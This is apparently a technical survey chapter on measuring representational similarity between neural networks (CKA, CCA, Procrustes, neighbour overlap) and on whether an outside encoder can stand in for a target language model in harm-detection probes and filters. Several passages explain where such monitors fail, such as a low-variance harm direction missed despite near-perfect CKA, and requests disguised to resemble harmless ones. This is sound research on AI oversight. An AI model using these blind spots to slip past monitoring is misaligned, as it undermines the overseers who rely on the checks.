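Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed instead. For each model, build an n × n table whose entry for texts i and j is the dot product of their centred vectors. The two tables now have the same shape, whatever the widths of the models. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these tables, as if each were one long vector. A shorter way to compute it is

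CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 0.84 for the five texts. Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling don't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others can. CKA is a global measure because every pair of texts enters the sum and texts far from the average count most.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers that had the same design but different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with only 1.4% for mean CCA. The result helped make CKA popular, but it is weaker evidence for preferring CKA on language models. On transformers, the kind of network behind language models, all the measures worked reasonably well, and a version of CCA was among the best two.

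| Measure | What it ignores | Structure | Five texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Global | 0.81 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 2 | Anything that keeps the neighbour lists | Local | 0.80 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Global | 0.41 (0 is best) |
| Mean CCA | Shift and any invertible linear transformation | Global | 0.92 |
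| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Global | 0.84 |

### How a near-perfect score can miss harm

Suppose the target represents texts along eleven independent directions. Ten of them encode topic, style and so on, and each has variance 1. The eleventh encodes whether a text is harmful. Half the texts are harmful and have a value of +0.32 on this direction, and the harmless half have −0.32, so its variance is 0.1. A probe on that direction separates the two groups perfectly. If an encoder is identical except that it lacks the eleventh direction, its average vectors for harmful and harmless texts are the same, and no probe on it can do better than chance.

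Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA in a form that makes the result easy to compute:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the two models' main directions, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between direction i in one model and direction j in the other. The ten common directions each contribute 1 to the numerator. The denominator is √10.01 for the target, because 0.1² is 0.01, and √10 for the encoder. So

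CKA = 10 / √(10 × 10.01) ≈ 0.9995

Harm has 1% of the target's variance, but because the formula squares the variances, it has only 0.1% of the weight.

The other measures do little better. Mean CCA is exactly 1, because it averages over the narrower model's ten directions and all ten match. If the encoder had random noise in place of the eleventh direction, mean CCA would fall to 10/11, or 0.91, while CKA would still be 0.999. CCA is more sensitive in that case because it counts every direction equally, but in a model with 4,096 directions, losing one would lower the mean by only 0.0002. The Procrustes distance is 0.10. For mutual neighbours, dropping the harm direction lowers the squared distance between a harmful and a harmless text by 0.4, compared with an average of about 20 over all pairs. This can reorder two candidate neighbours only if their squared distances from the text differ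 by 0.4 or less.

Real concepts can lie partly in such low-variance directions, as Alpman and Altun found for hard maths problems.

The choice of anchors affects the score as much as the choice of measure does. If the researcher picks texts that are nearly alike in topic and style, so that each of the ten directions has variance 0.01, but half the texts are still harmful, the same two models have a CKA of √(0.001/0.011), or 0.30. A similarity score always describes two models on a particular set of texts. An overseer interested in harm should use anchors that differ in harm and little else, such as pairs of requests that differ by a word or two.

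### What identical outputs guarantee

All these measures need the target's activations, but an overseer may have only its outputs. For one layer, it has been proved that two models with the same outputs must also have similar internal representations.

Roeder and colleagues consider models that compute probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the vector at the last layer, g(y) is a vector for the token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Now take a second model, f′ and g′, that gives the same probabilities for every text and token. The proof takes three steps:

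1. Divide the probability of one token, a, by that of another, b. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).
2. Do the same for M pairs of tokens, where M is the width of the vectors, and put the differences into two M × M matrices, L′ and L. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every text.

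For example, suppose each vector is a single number, and the vectors for "yes" and "no" differ by 1.5 in the first model and by 0.5 in the second. If both models put the odds of "yes" over "no" at 20 to 1, the natural logarithm of the odds is about 3, so f is about 2 and f′ is about 6. For any other text, f′ will again be three times f.

This result, called linear identifiability, depends on assumptions that an outside encoder does not meet. If they were met, any linear harm probe on one model's last layer would have an exact counterpart on the other's, even for texts that the target misreads. The map claim and the tracking claim would then both hold at that layer.

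| What the theorem assumes | An embedding model and a language model |
|---|---|
| Both models give probabilities over the same set of labels | One scores passages against a query, and the other scores next tokens |
| The probabilities are equal for every input | There are no common probabilities to compare |
| The vectors have the same width | Often false |
| The labels outnumber the coordinates, and their vectors span the whole space | Usually true of each model on its own |
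| The vectors come from the last layer | Safety probes often read a middle layer |

Contrastive models can also be linearly related, because their loss has the same form as the formula above, with passages in place of tokens. Roeder and colleagues include several contrastive models in their family. Two embedding models that gave the same matching probabilities for every query and passage would be linearly related if they also met the other conditions. This guarantee does not cover an embedding model and a language model, even if one started from the other's weights, because they predict different things.

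The theorem's restriction to the last layer matters in practice. Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. They found much higher correlations between the models' last layers than between the three earlier layers they tried. This agrees with the theorem, but it is not encouraging for people who use probes on middle layers.

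### When outputs are only close

No two separately trained models have identical outputs. An overseer could still train a surrogate to imitate the target, so that it predicts tokens from the same vocabulary and comes close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of

Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that their representations are linearly similar. They built two models that arrange their label vectors around a circle in different orders. In both, each input lies near its correct label. As the label vectors get longer, both models become more certain of the correct label, and the order of the other labels hardly affects the probabilities. When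 the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA between the two models never exceeded 0.001.

Something similar happened in ordinary training when Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice with two-number vectors. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other. The two runs had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without producing nearly equal outputs. Two-number vectors also leave unusually little room for arranging the classes. In another experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

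A distance that does give a guarantee appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities. Shift each model's logits so that they average zero, and take the squared difference, summed over labels and averaged over inputs:

d² = average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

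where u and u′ are the two lists of logits. Then

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where m is the width of the vectors and μ is the smallest variance of the logits along any of the m directions they use. A second theorem covers concepts: if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, some linear probe on the other comes close, with an error that shrinks in proportion to d².

Unlikely labels count fully in d² but hardly at all in KL divergence. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ, d² is at most (4 log²τ / τ) times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001, which most people would call excellent imitation, therefore limits d² only to about 23,000 at best.

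A model trained to imitate another's outputs can lose other information that the original represents. Nielsen and colleagues tested this on bird pictures. Their teacher, a network with ten-number vectors, named the species correctly in 91% of pictures, and a linear probe could read an attribute such as crest colour with 92% accuracy. They then trained students to match the teacher's species probabilities. Students trained with KL divergence reached 93% on species, but the probe's accuracy on attributes fell to 6%, when guessing would give 3%. Students trained on the logits reached 92% on species, and the probe's accuracy on attributes was 72% to 75%. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with large language models, whose wider vectors and richer outputs may preserve more.

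Matching logits is the better method for an overseer who wants a surrogate with the target's concepts, but it requires a score for every token. Some developers still offer a few token probabilities, but only for the likely tokens, to which KL divergence already gives the most weight. An outside encoder has no logits in common with the target to match. Under the theorems, its vectors could still resemble the target's, and Nielsen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that learned representations are often similar across architectures, datasets and training losses, for reasons that identifiability theory does not yet explain.

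## Whether models converge on the same representation

Separately trained models often have similar representations, and the best-known explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In the paper of that name, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The hypothesis compares training data to the shadows, and holds that models recover more of the world behind them as they grow and train on more data and tasks.

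The hypothesis describes a trend, but an overseer deciding whether to use an outside encoder needs to know how similar it is to the target model now. Rising agreement would support the hypothesis even if it were still too low for the encoder to be of much use.

### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why training should make models more alike, and then a mathematical case in which it makes them identical.

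Huh and colleagues argue that a model that has to do more tasks has less choice of representation, because fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a very large number of tasks. But tasks restrict a network's outputs, and Braun and colleagues show algebraically that its hidden vectors can change a great deal without changing any output. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to models that do many tasks well, because a specialised system may perform well by using shortcuts. Developers give their models different safety training, so the tasks that shape how a model handles harmful requests are probably among those that models share least.

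Model size also matters because a larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to get close to the best solution. Smaller models may settle on different approximations. For models with different training objectives, this argument holds only if the objectives have similar optima. Nobody has shown that matching questions to passages has a similar optimum to predicting the next token.

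Larger networks could also fit the same data in more complicated ways, but the reply is that deep networks favour simple fits, partly because of explicit penalties such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. This preference could also answer the algebraic objection if it singles out one of the many equivalent representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) proves that it does in a very simple network, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. With weight decay, two runs from different random starts approach the same distances between their representations of the inputs as the amount of data grows, whereas without it the distances generally differ however much data the runs get. However, several of the theory's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

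The mathematical case concerns contrastive learners, the family to which most embedding models belong. Imagine a world made of separate events, and a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two vectors is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. If "poison" and "antidote" each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.2%, they co-occur 20 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is about 3. If "poison" and "bicycle" co-occur as often as they would by chance, their PMI is 0.

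Suppose that every event has exactly one description and one picture. Descriptions then co-occur as often as the matching pictures do, so a text network and an image network learn the same dot products up to a constant. The constant cancels when we convert the dot products to distances, so the distances between vectors are the same in both models, and a rotation, reflection or shift maps one model's vectors onto the other's.

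Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations do not map one-to-one onto the world. A picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description conveys all of a solar eclipse. Two text models avoid this problem because they process the same words, but they learn from different co-occurrences. An embedding model learns which questions go with which answers, while a language model learns which words follow which.

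Even two contrastive learners can disagree about distances. Shi and colleagues analysed a pair with different contrastive losses but the same co-occurrence statistics. If D is the squared distance between two inputs in the first model, the second model's squared distance approaches

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 in the first model become 0.79 and 1.73 in the second. The order of the distances is the same, so every input keeps its nearest neighbours, but the second pair goes from twice as far apart as the first to only about one and a half times as far. The argument for convergence therefore gives better support for shared neighbours than for shared distances.

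### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs of places through 78 vision models and compared each photograph's ten nearest neighbours across models. Models that did well on more of the 19 image-classification tasks tested had more of these neighbours in common.

A second test gave vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and gave language models the captions. A neighbour counted as shared if the same image-caption pair was on both models' lists of neighbours. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, and more detailed captions raised the overlap. The highest score was about 0.16, compared with 0.01 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

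"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses neighbour overlap because CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models with the same kind of input. It suggests that exact similarities between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. It reports the best score over all pairs of layers. It also averages each caption's token vectors, because the last token alone, which many safety probes read, showed no strong agreement with vision models.

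### Correcting for chance

Two unrelated models can have a positive similarity score, and Gröger and colleagues found that this chance level rises with model size. For linear CKA, Shi and colleagues give the average score of two models whose inputs have been paired at random as

chance CKA = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs, and D₁ and D₂ are the models' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which their variance is spread. With 1,024 inputs and a vision model of effective dimension 100, a language model of effective dimension 25 would score 0.05 by chance, and one of effective dimension 400 would score 0.20. The larger language model would appear more similar to the vision model even if neither had anything in common with it.

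Depth also inflates scores. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical chance score.

The correction measures the chance level directly by shuffling:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that each caption is paired with the wrong image. Use the same shuffle at every layer, recompute all the scores and keep the highest.
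3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 200.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores and the real one together, and take the value 95% of the way up, the 191st of 201. This is the threshold τ.
5. If the real score s is no higher than τ, the corrected score is 0. Otherwise it is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so a perfect score of 1 remains 1.

Suppose the smaller language model above has a raw CKA of 0.25 and the larger one 0.33, and the thresholds are close to the chance levels of 0.05 and 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.21 and 0.16, so similarity falls with model size after correction, even though the raw scores rise.

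Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on unrelated random vectors. Raw scores grew with width and depth, while corrected scores stayed at zero. They then repeated the image-caption test on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, and measured the correlation between similarity and the language models' ability. After correction, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. As the language models' ability increased, they agreed more with the vision models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

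The paper therefore proposes a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. If two models have the same distances between inputs, they also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic version implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse.

Shi and colleagues object that the correction can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, but the highest real score may come from a different pair with a much lower chance level. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the correction did not change the sign of the CKA trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

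*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the correction but disputes the word "local". The paper points out that neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on distances, so comparing the two confuses scale (local or global) with strictness (whether distances count). It adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, this measure links all the items into a network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also rose with model size, and its correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.97.

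They then required the shared links to have similar lengths. At a setting where a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of a link's weight, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its previous value and the tree score to 35%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores somewhat, but their rise with model size also weakened.

The new measure, which is based on a minimum spanning tree, is less global than it looks because it largely repeats the local evidence. Shi and colleagues prove that such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and they find that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. All three papers find that models increasingly agree about which items are close together but agree much less about distances.

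### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may just be the only others of the same general kind. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. It mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters.

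| Items searched | Overlap, 10 neighbours | Overlap, 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the overlap stayed stable.

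Shi and colleagues reply that ten neighbours in a larger collection cover shorter distances, so the fall comes at least partly from a change of scale. That is true, but Koepke and colleagues are asking about those shorter distances, and two models with the same representation would agree at every scale. Pairs of models with the same kind of input kept much higher overlaps in the larger collections, from 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues' result also weakens the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the "local" neighbourhoods that survived the permutation correction were the nearest 1%, which is still coarse.

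Agreement between language and vision models has also levelled off as language models get stronger. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, with the original method. When they measured strength by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by next-word prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They varied only the language models, so a better vision model might still raise the maximum agreement.

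Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words. That agreement reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. Agreement between vision and language was highest when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions of each representation, and it fell as they added finer ones.

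### Agreement between text models

An outside encoder and a target language model both process text, so results on pictures and captions are only indirect evidence of how well they agree. Two text models should agree more than a picture model and a text model do, because they receive the same words, whereas a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. In some tests, their agreement is very high. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families captions of photographs from the same ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, the models ordered the distances between captions almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98.

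Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much less agreement on ordinary web text. Their 16 models included encoders that only read text, versions of GPT-2, and more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. RSA over all pairs of texts averaged about 0.53. They then gave weight only to pairs in which one text was among the other's closest neighbours in either model. Agreement fell to 0.31 when neighbourhoods covered 20% of the collection, and to about 0.10 when they covered 0.5%. Part of this fall is expected, because a correlation is usually lower over a narrow range of distances. Still, two models that agree well overall can differ on which of several similar texts are closest.

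The difference between 0.98 and 0.53 probably comes from the models and the texts. Six modern language models have more in common than a mixture that includes small older encoders, and captions describe concrete, visible things. A modern embedding model adapted from a language model may be more like the six language models, but neither paper compared such an embedding model with a language model on requests that differ in how harmful they are. Wu and Khosla used a safety classifier to filter offensive material out of their data.

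Another experiment tested which features of a sentence the agreement between models depends on. It compared the distances between original sentences in one model with the distances between original and altered sentences in another.

| Change to the sentences | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded with the same meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Words shuffled | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.43 | 0.18 |
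| Roles swapped, as in "The doctor advised the president" | – | Almost unchanged |

So the agreement goes beyond vocabulary, since it persists when the text is reworded and drops sharply when the words are shuffled. But swapping who did what to whom made almost no difference. Each model may well represent these roles, but the similarity score barely depends on whether both models represent them in the same way. Intent often depends on roles. For example, "My neighbour wants to poison my dog" and "I want to poison my neighbour's dog" contain nearly the same words but attribute the intent to different people.

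Agreement also depends on how far the models have processed the text. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and recorded activations at the last token of each problem. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones.

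This fits the distinction between a property of the text and a state of the target. Models encode a question in similar ways and then differ in what they do with it. But part of the drop may have a less interesting explanation, because late layers prepare the next token and models from different families have different vocabularies. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, which share a vocabulary, the last layers were more similar across sizes than the earlier layers they tried.

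Usama and Chang also found that two models can have very similar representations and still give different answers. Middle-layer CKA was 0.951 on problems where the two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. These are raw scores on subsets of different sizes, and chance CKA is higher on smaller sets, so the direction of the difference may not be reliable. Even so, a score of 0.951 on problems where the models disagreed isn't evidence that one model tracks the other.

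A high CKA score doesn't by itself show that two models have learned the same thing. In one test, networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained networks. The random networks had not been trained on anything, so similar architecture and identical input are enough to produce a high score. A researcher who wants to show that an encoder and a target have learned the same thing should at least compare their score with that of untrained copies.

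Similarity on one set of inputs also may not carry over to another. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. For every two sets, they tested whether the pairs most similar on one were also most similar on the other. The correlation averaged 0.756, so the ranking of pairs largely carried over, but the similarity values often did not. Similarities on medical images and photographs of aircraft correlated poorly with those on most other sets.

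The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best. Similarities between models trained on labelled images and models trained on images with text carried over worst. These groups also differed in their training data, so the objective may not be the only cause. On ImageNet, many pairs of models performed well but had quite different representations.

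Nobody has repeated this study with text models. If the pattern holds for them, the similarity between a contrastive encoder and a next-token predictor on Wikipedia sentences might be a poor predictor of their similarity on jailbreaks.

### What the shared structure represents

Suppose an encoder and a target arranged requests in the same way, and the same direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones in both. Philosophers have questioned whether this would show that the two models represent the same thing.

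Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The same brain state occurs when a person sees a dog and when they mistake a horse for a dog in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and the person hasn't made a mistake. Correlation alone can't show whether the state represents this or just "dog". Comparing two systems doesn't help either, because both may respond to horses in bad light.

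The same problem arises with harm. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in a test set might represent harm, violent vocabulary, or the kind of request that models usually refuse. An encoder and a target could share the direction whichever of these it represents. Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. On these theories, we would have to study how the target's later layers use the direction to find out what it represents there, which comes close to testing the control claim.

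Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, find the evidence more convincing. They accept that models of text, images and brain signals share a common structure, but reject the inference that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the fact that people on Earth produced all the data.

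An overseer doesn't have to settle the metaphysical question, but where to expect agreement between models still depends on why they are alike. If they are alike because they learned from similar human text, they should agree about what that text makes clear, such as that poisoning a dog is harmful. They don't share a developer's private safety training, so there is less reason to expect agreement about its effects.

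### What convergence would imply about harmful intent

The versions of the hypothesis differ in what they would let an overseer conclude about a single fine-grained concept.

| Version | What an overseer could conclude about harmful intent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same distances for all texts | After a rotation, every linear probe on the encoder also works on the target | Weak; untrue of current models |
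| Same order of distances | Each request has the same nearest neighbours in both models | Proved for two idealised contrastive learners |
| Shared local neighbourhoods | Many of a request's neighbours are the same | Good for the nearest 1%, weaker for closer neighbours |
| Shared coarse structure | Both models separate broad topics, such as poisons and cookery | Strong |

The first version would be enough for tracking. If all distances agreed, including distances to requests the target misreads, the encoder would place those requests where the target does. Even then, the two models could respond differently, because identical representations can feed into different final layers.

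If the encoder and the target model agree only on which examples are nearest to each other, a linear probe is not guaranteed to carry over, but a filter that compares a new request with labelled examples might. Suppose the filter takes a majority vote among the ten nearest examples, and the ten nearest in the target's space are all harmful. If six of those are also among the encoder's ten nearest, the vote comes out harmful whatever the other four are, but if only four are, the remaining six could outvote them. Koepke and colleagues found overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 for models with the same kind of input, a range that extends both below and above the six in ten needed to guarantee a harmful vote. In practice the other neighbours will often be harmful too, because they come from the same region. The vote is least reliable for requests that closely resemble harmless ones, which are the kind that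 someone hiding their intent will write.

If models share only coarse structure, an outside encoder can stand in for the target in even fewer cases. It could identify requests about poison, but it could not reliably distinguish a worried dog owner's request from a would-be poisoner's.

The Platonic hypothesis can also be stated in terms of concepts rather than distances. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formulates it as the claim that all observations come from one hidden space, through a separate process for each kind of data, and that learning reverses those processes. Many methods for extracting concepts also assume that the hidden representation is sparse, meaning that only a few of its components are active for any one observation. If harmful intent were one of those components, separately trained models could each recover it, even if their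 overall geometry differed.

This version would help an overseer most, because it concerns the concept itself and doesn't need the rest of the representation to match. But the methods assume sparsity, and the evidence on convergence doesn't show that harmful intent is a single component. A text may also contain too little information to determine what its writer intends, so two models could agree completely about the text and both be guessing about the intent.

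## Translating one model's representation into another's

Two models' vector spaces have different axes, so a harm direction found in an encoder's space can't be used directly in the target model's space. Using it there requires a map that estimates one model's vector for a text from the other's. Some methods for building this map need both models' vectors for the same texts, while others need only an unpaired collection of vectors from each model.

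### Paired vectors

With paired vectors, the researcher starts from the same two tables as the similarity measures, X for the encoder and Y for the target. After centring both, the researcher looks for a matrix W that brings XW close to Y. Ridge regression minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The λ term penalises large entries in W. A map from 3,072 numbers to 4,096 has 12.6 million entries, so with only 1,000 anchors, an unpenalised map can fit every anchor exactly and still translate new texts very inaccurately.

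The orthogonal Procrustes method uses the rotation or reflection Q behind the Procrustes distance. The singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, gives Q directly:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and then Q = UVᵀ

Q keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch, Σ. Take four anchors with invented vectors:

| Text | Encoder | Target |
|---|---|---|
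| Cake recipe | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Tax question | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Threat | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| Thank-you note | (0, −1) | (3, 0) |

The target's space is the encoder's rotated by 90 degrees, with the hostility axis stretched by a factor of three. With semicolons separating matrix rows, XᵀY is [0, 8; −6, 0]. Its singular value decomposition has U = [1, 0; 0, 1], singular values 8 and 6, and Vᵀ = [0, 1; −1, 0]. So Q = UVᵀ is [0, 1; −1, 0], which maps any (a, b) to (−b, a). Q maps the recipe to its exact position in the target's space, but it maps the threat to (−1, 0), which has the right direction and a third of the right length.

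Ridge regression with λ = 0 fits all four texts exactly. With λ = 2, it maps the recipe to (0, 1.6), 80% of the right length, and the threat to (−1.5, 0), only 50% of the right length. The penalty shrinks a direction more when the encoder's anchors vary less along it, so if harm is a low-variance direction in the encoder, ridge regression understates it. This may partly explain why, in Alpman and Altun's experiments, ridge regression fitted activations better than a rotation did but transferred probes slightly less well.

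The same method works when the two models have different widths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the map for this case, which keeps only the directions that the anchors match between the models and rotates within them. There are at most n − 1 such directions for n anchors, so a map built from 1,000 anchors drops at least 2,073 of an encoder's 3,072 directions, and any of the dropped directions could represent harm.

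Theory gives more reason to expect a rotation between two embedding models than between an embedding model and a language model. According to results that Murphy and Brostow summarise, contrastive training determines a representation up to a rotation, while next-token prediction determines it only up to an invertible linear map, which can also stretch it. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that the representation is determined up to a rotation for one family of networks, which learn from pairs of inputs treated as views of the same thing. If two of these networks learn from pairs that relate the same states of the world, their representations match up to a rotation. Two embedding models trained on questions and answers come fairly close to that condition, whereas a chat model isn't trained on such pairs.

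Rotations work surprisingly well between language models. For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between each pair of models on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words. Adding the rotated directions to the receiving model's activations steered it towards those words 92% as well as adding directions carried over by ridge regression. They also rotated the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model into a model that processes images, and the second model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog.

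This is good evidence for the control claim when both models produce words. It doesn't obviously extend to an outside encoder, because an embedding model has no output vocabulary and so has no such directions to carry over. Computing these directions for the target model also requires access to its weights.

The paired texts need not be identical. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes fitting a rotation between single-language models using sentences and their translations. When the researchers put a rotated activation from an English model into a German model that was completing a factual sentence, the German model switched to the English model's answer in most cases. So a linear map can carry more than a sentence's topic if the input vector contains more.

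An encoder's vector may not contain all the information that the target model represents. A map only converts the encoder's vector into the target's coordinates, so it can't add information that only the target has. If the encoder gives two requests the same vector, neither a map nor a probe can distinguish them.

### Shared anchors

A relative representation avoids fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed list of anchors:

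r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Suppose an encoder maps two anchor texts to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new text to (3, 4). The new text's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8, so its description is (0.6, 0.8). If the target model's vectors are rotated by a quarter turn, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the text is at (−4, 3), but the description is still (0.6, 0.8). With k anchors, both models describe a text with k numbers, regardless of the width of their vectors, and a classifier that works on one model's descriptions can also work on the other's.

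The method assumes angles are the same in both models. If the target also stretches one direction threefold, as in the table of four anchors, the text lies at (−12, 3) and its description becomes (0.24, 0.97). A shift also changes the angles, so the vectors need centring first.

Moschella and colleagues compared two older sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words with 300 random anchors. The average cosine between a word's raw vectors in the two sets was 0.01, while the average between its relative representations was 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the same word. However, the lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 34% to 39%, so a word can be identified across models even when most of its neighbours differ.

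They then trained text classifiers on one encoder and ran them on another without further training. The encoders were four BERT-type models, and the scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, out of 100.

| Task | Same encoder, relative | Other encoder, relative | Other encoder, raw vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| Encyclopedia category | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
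| Product reviews, good or bad | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Product reviews, exact rating | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |

The relative versions do far better than chance but clearly worse than using a single encoder. Scores fell by about a third for exact ratings and by about 15% for the coarser good-or-bad ratings.

The choice and number of anchors also matter. Moschella and colleagues recommend drawing anchors from every class. In their image experiments, the largest losses came with an encoder whose vectors had more coordinates than there were anchors, probably because k anchors give each input only k numbers. If all the anchors were harmless cookery questions, those numbers might barely differ between a question about a recipe and one about poisoning someone.

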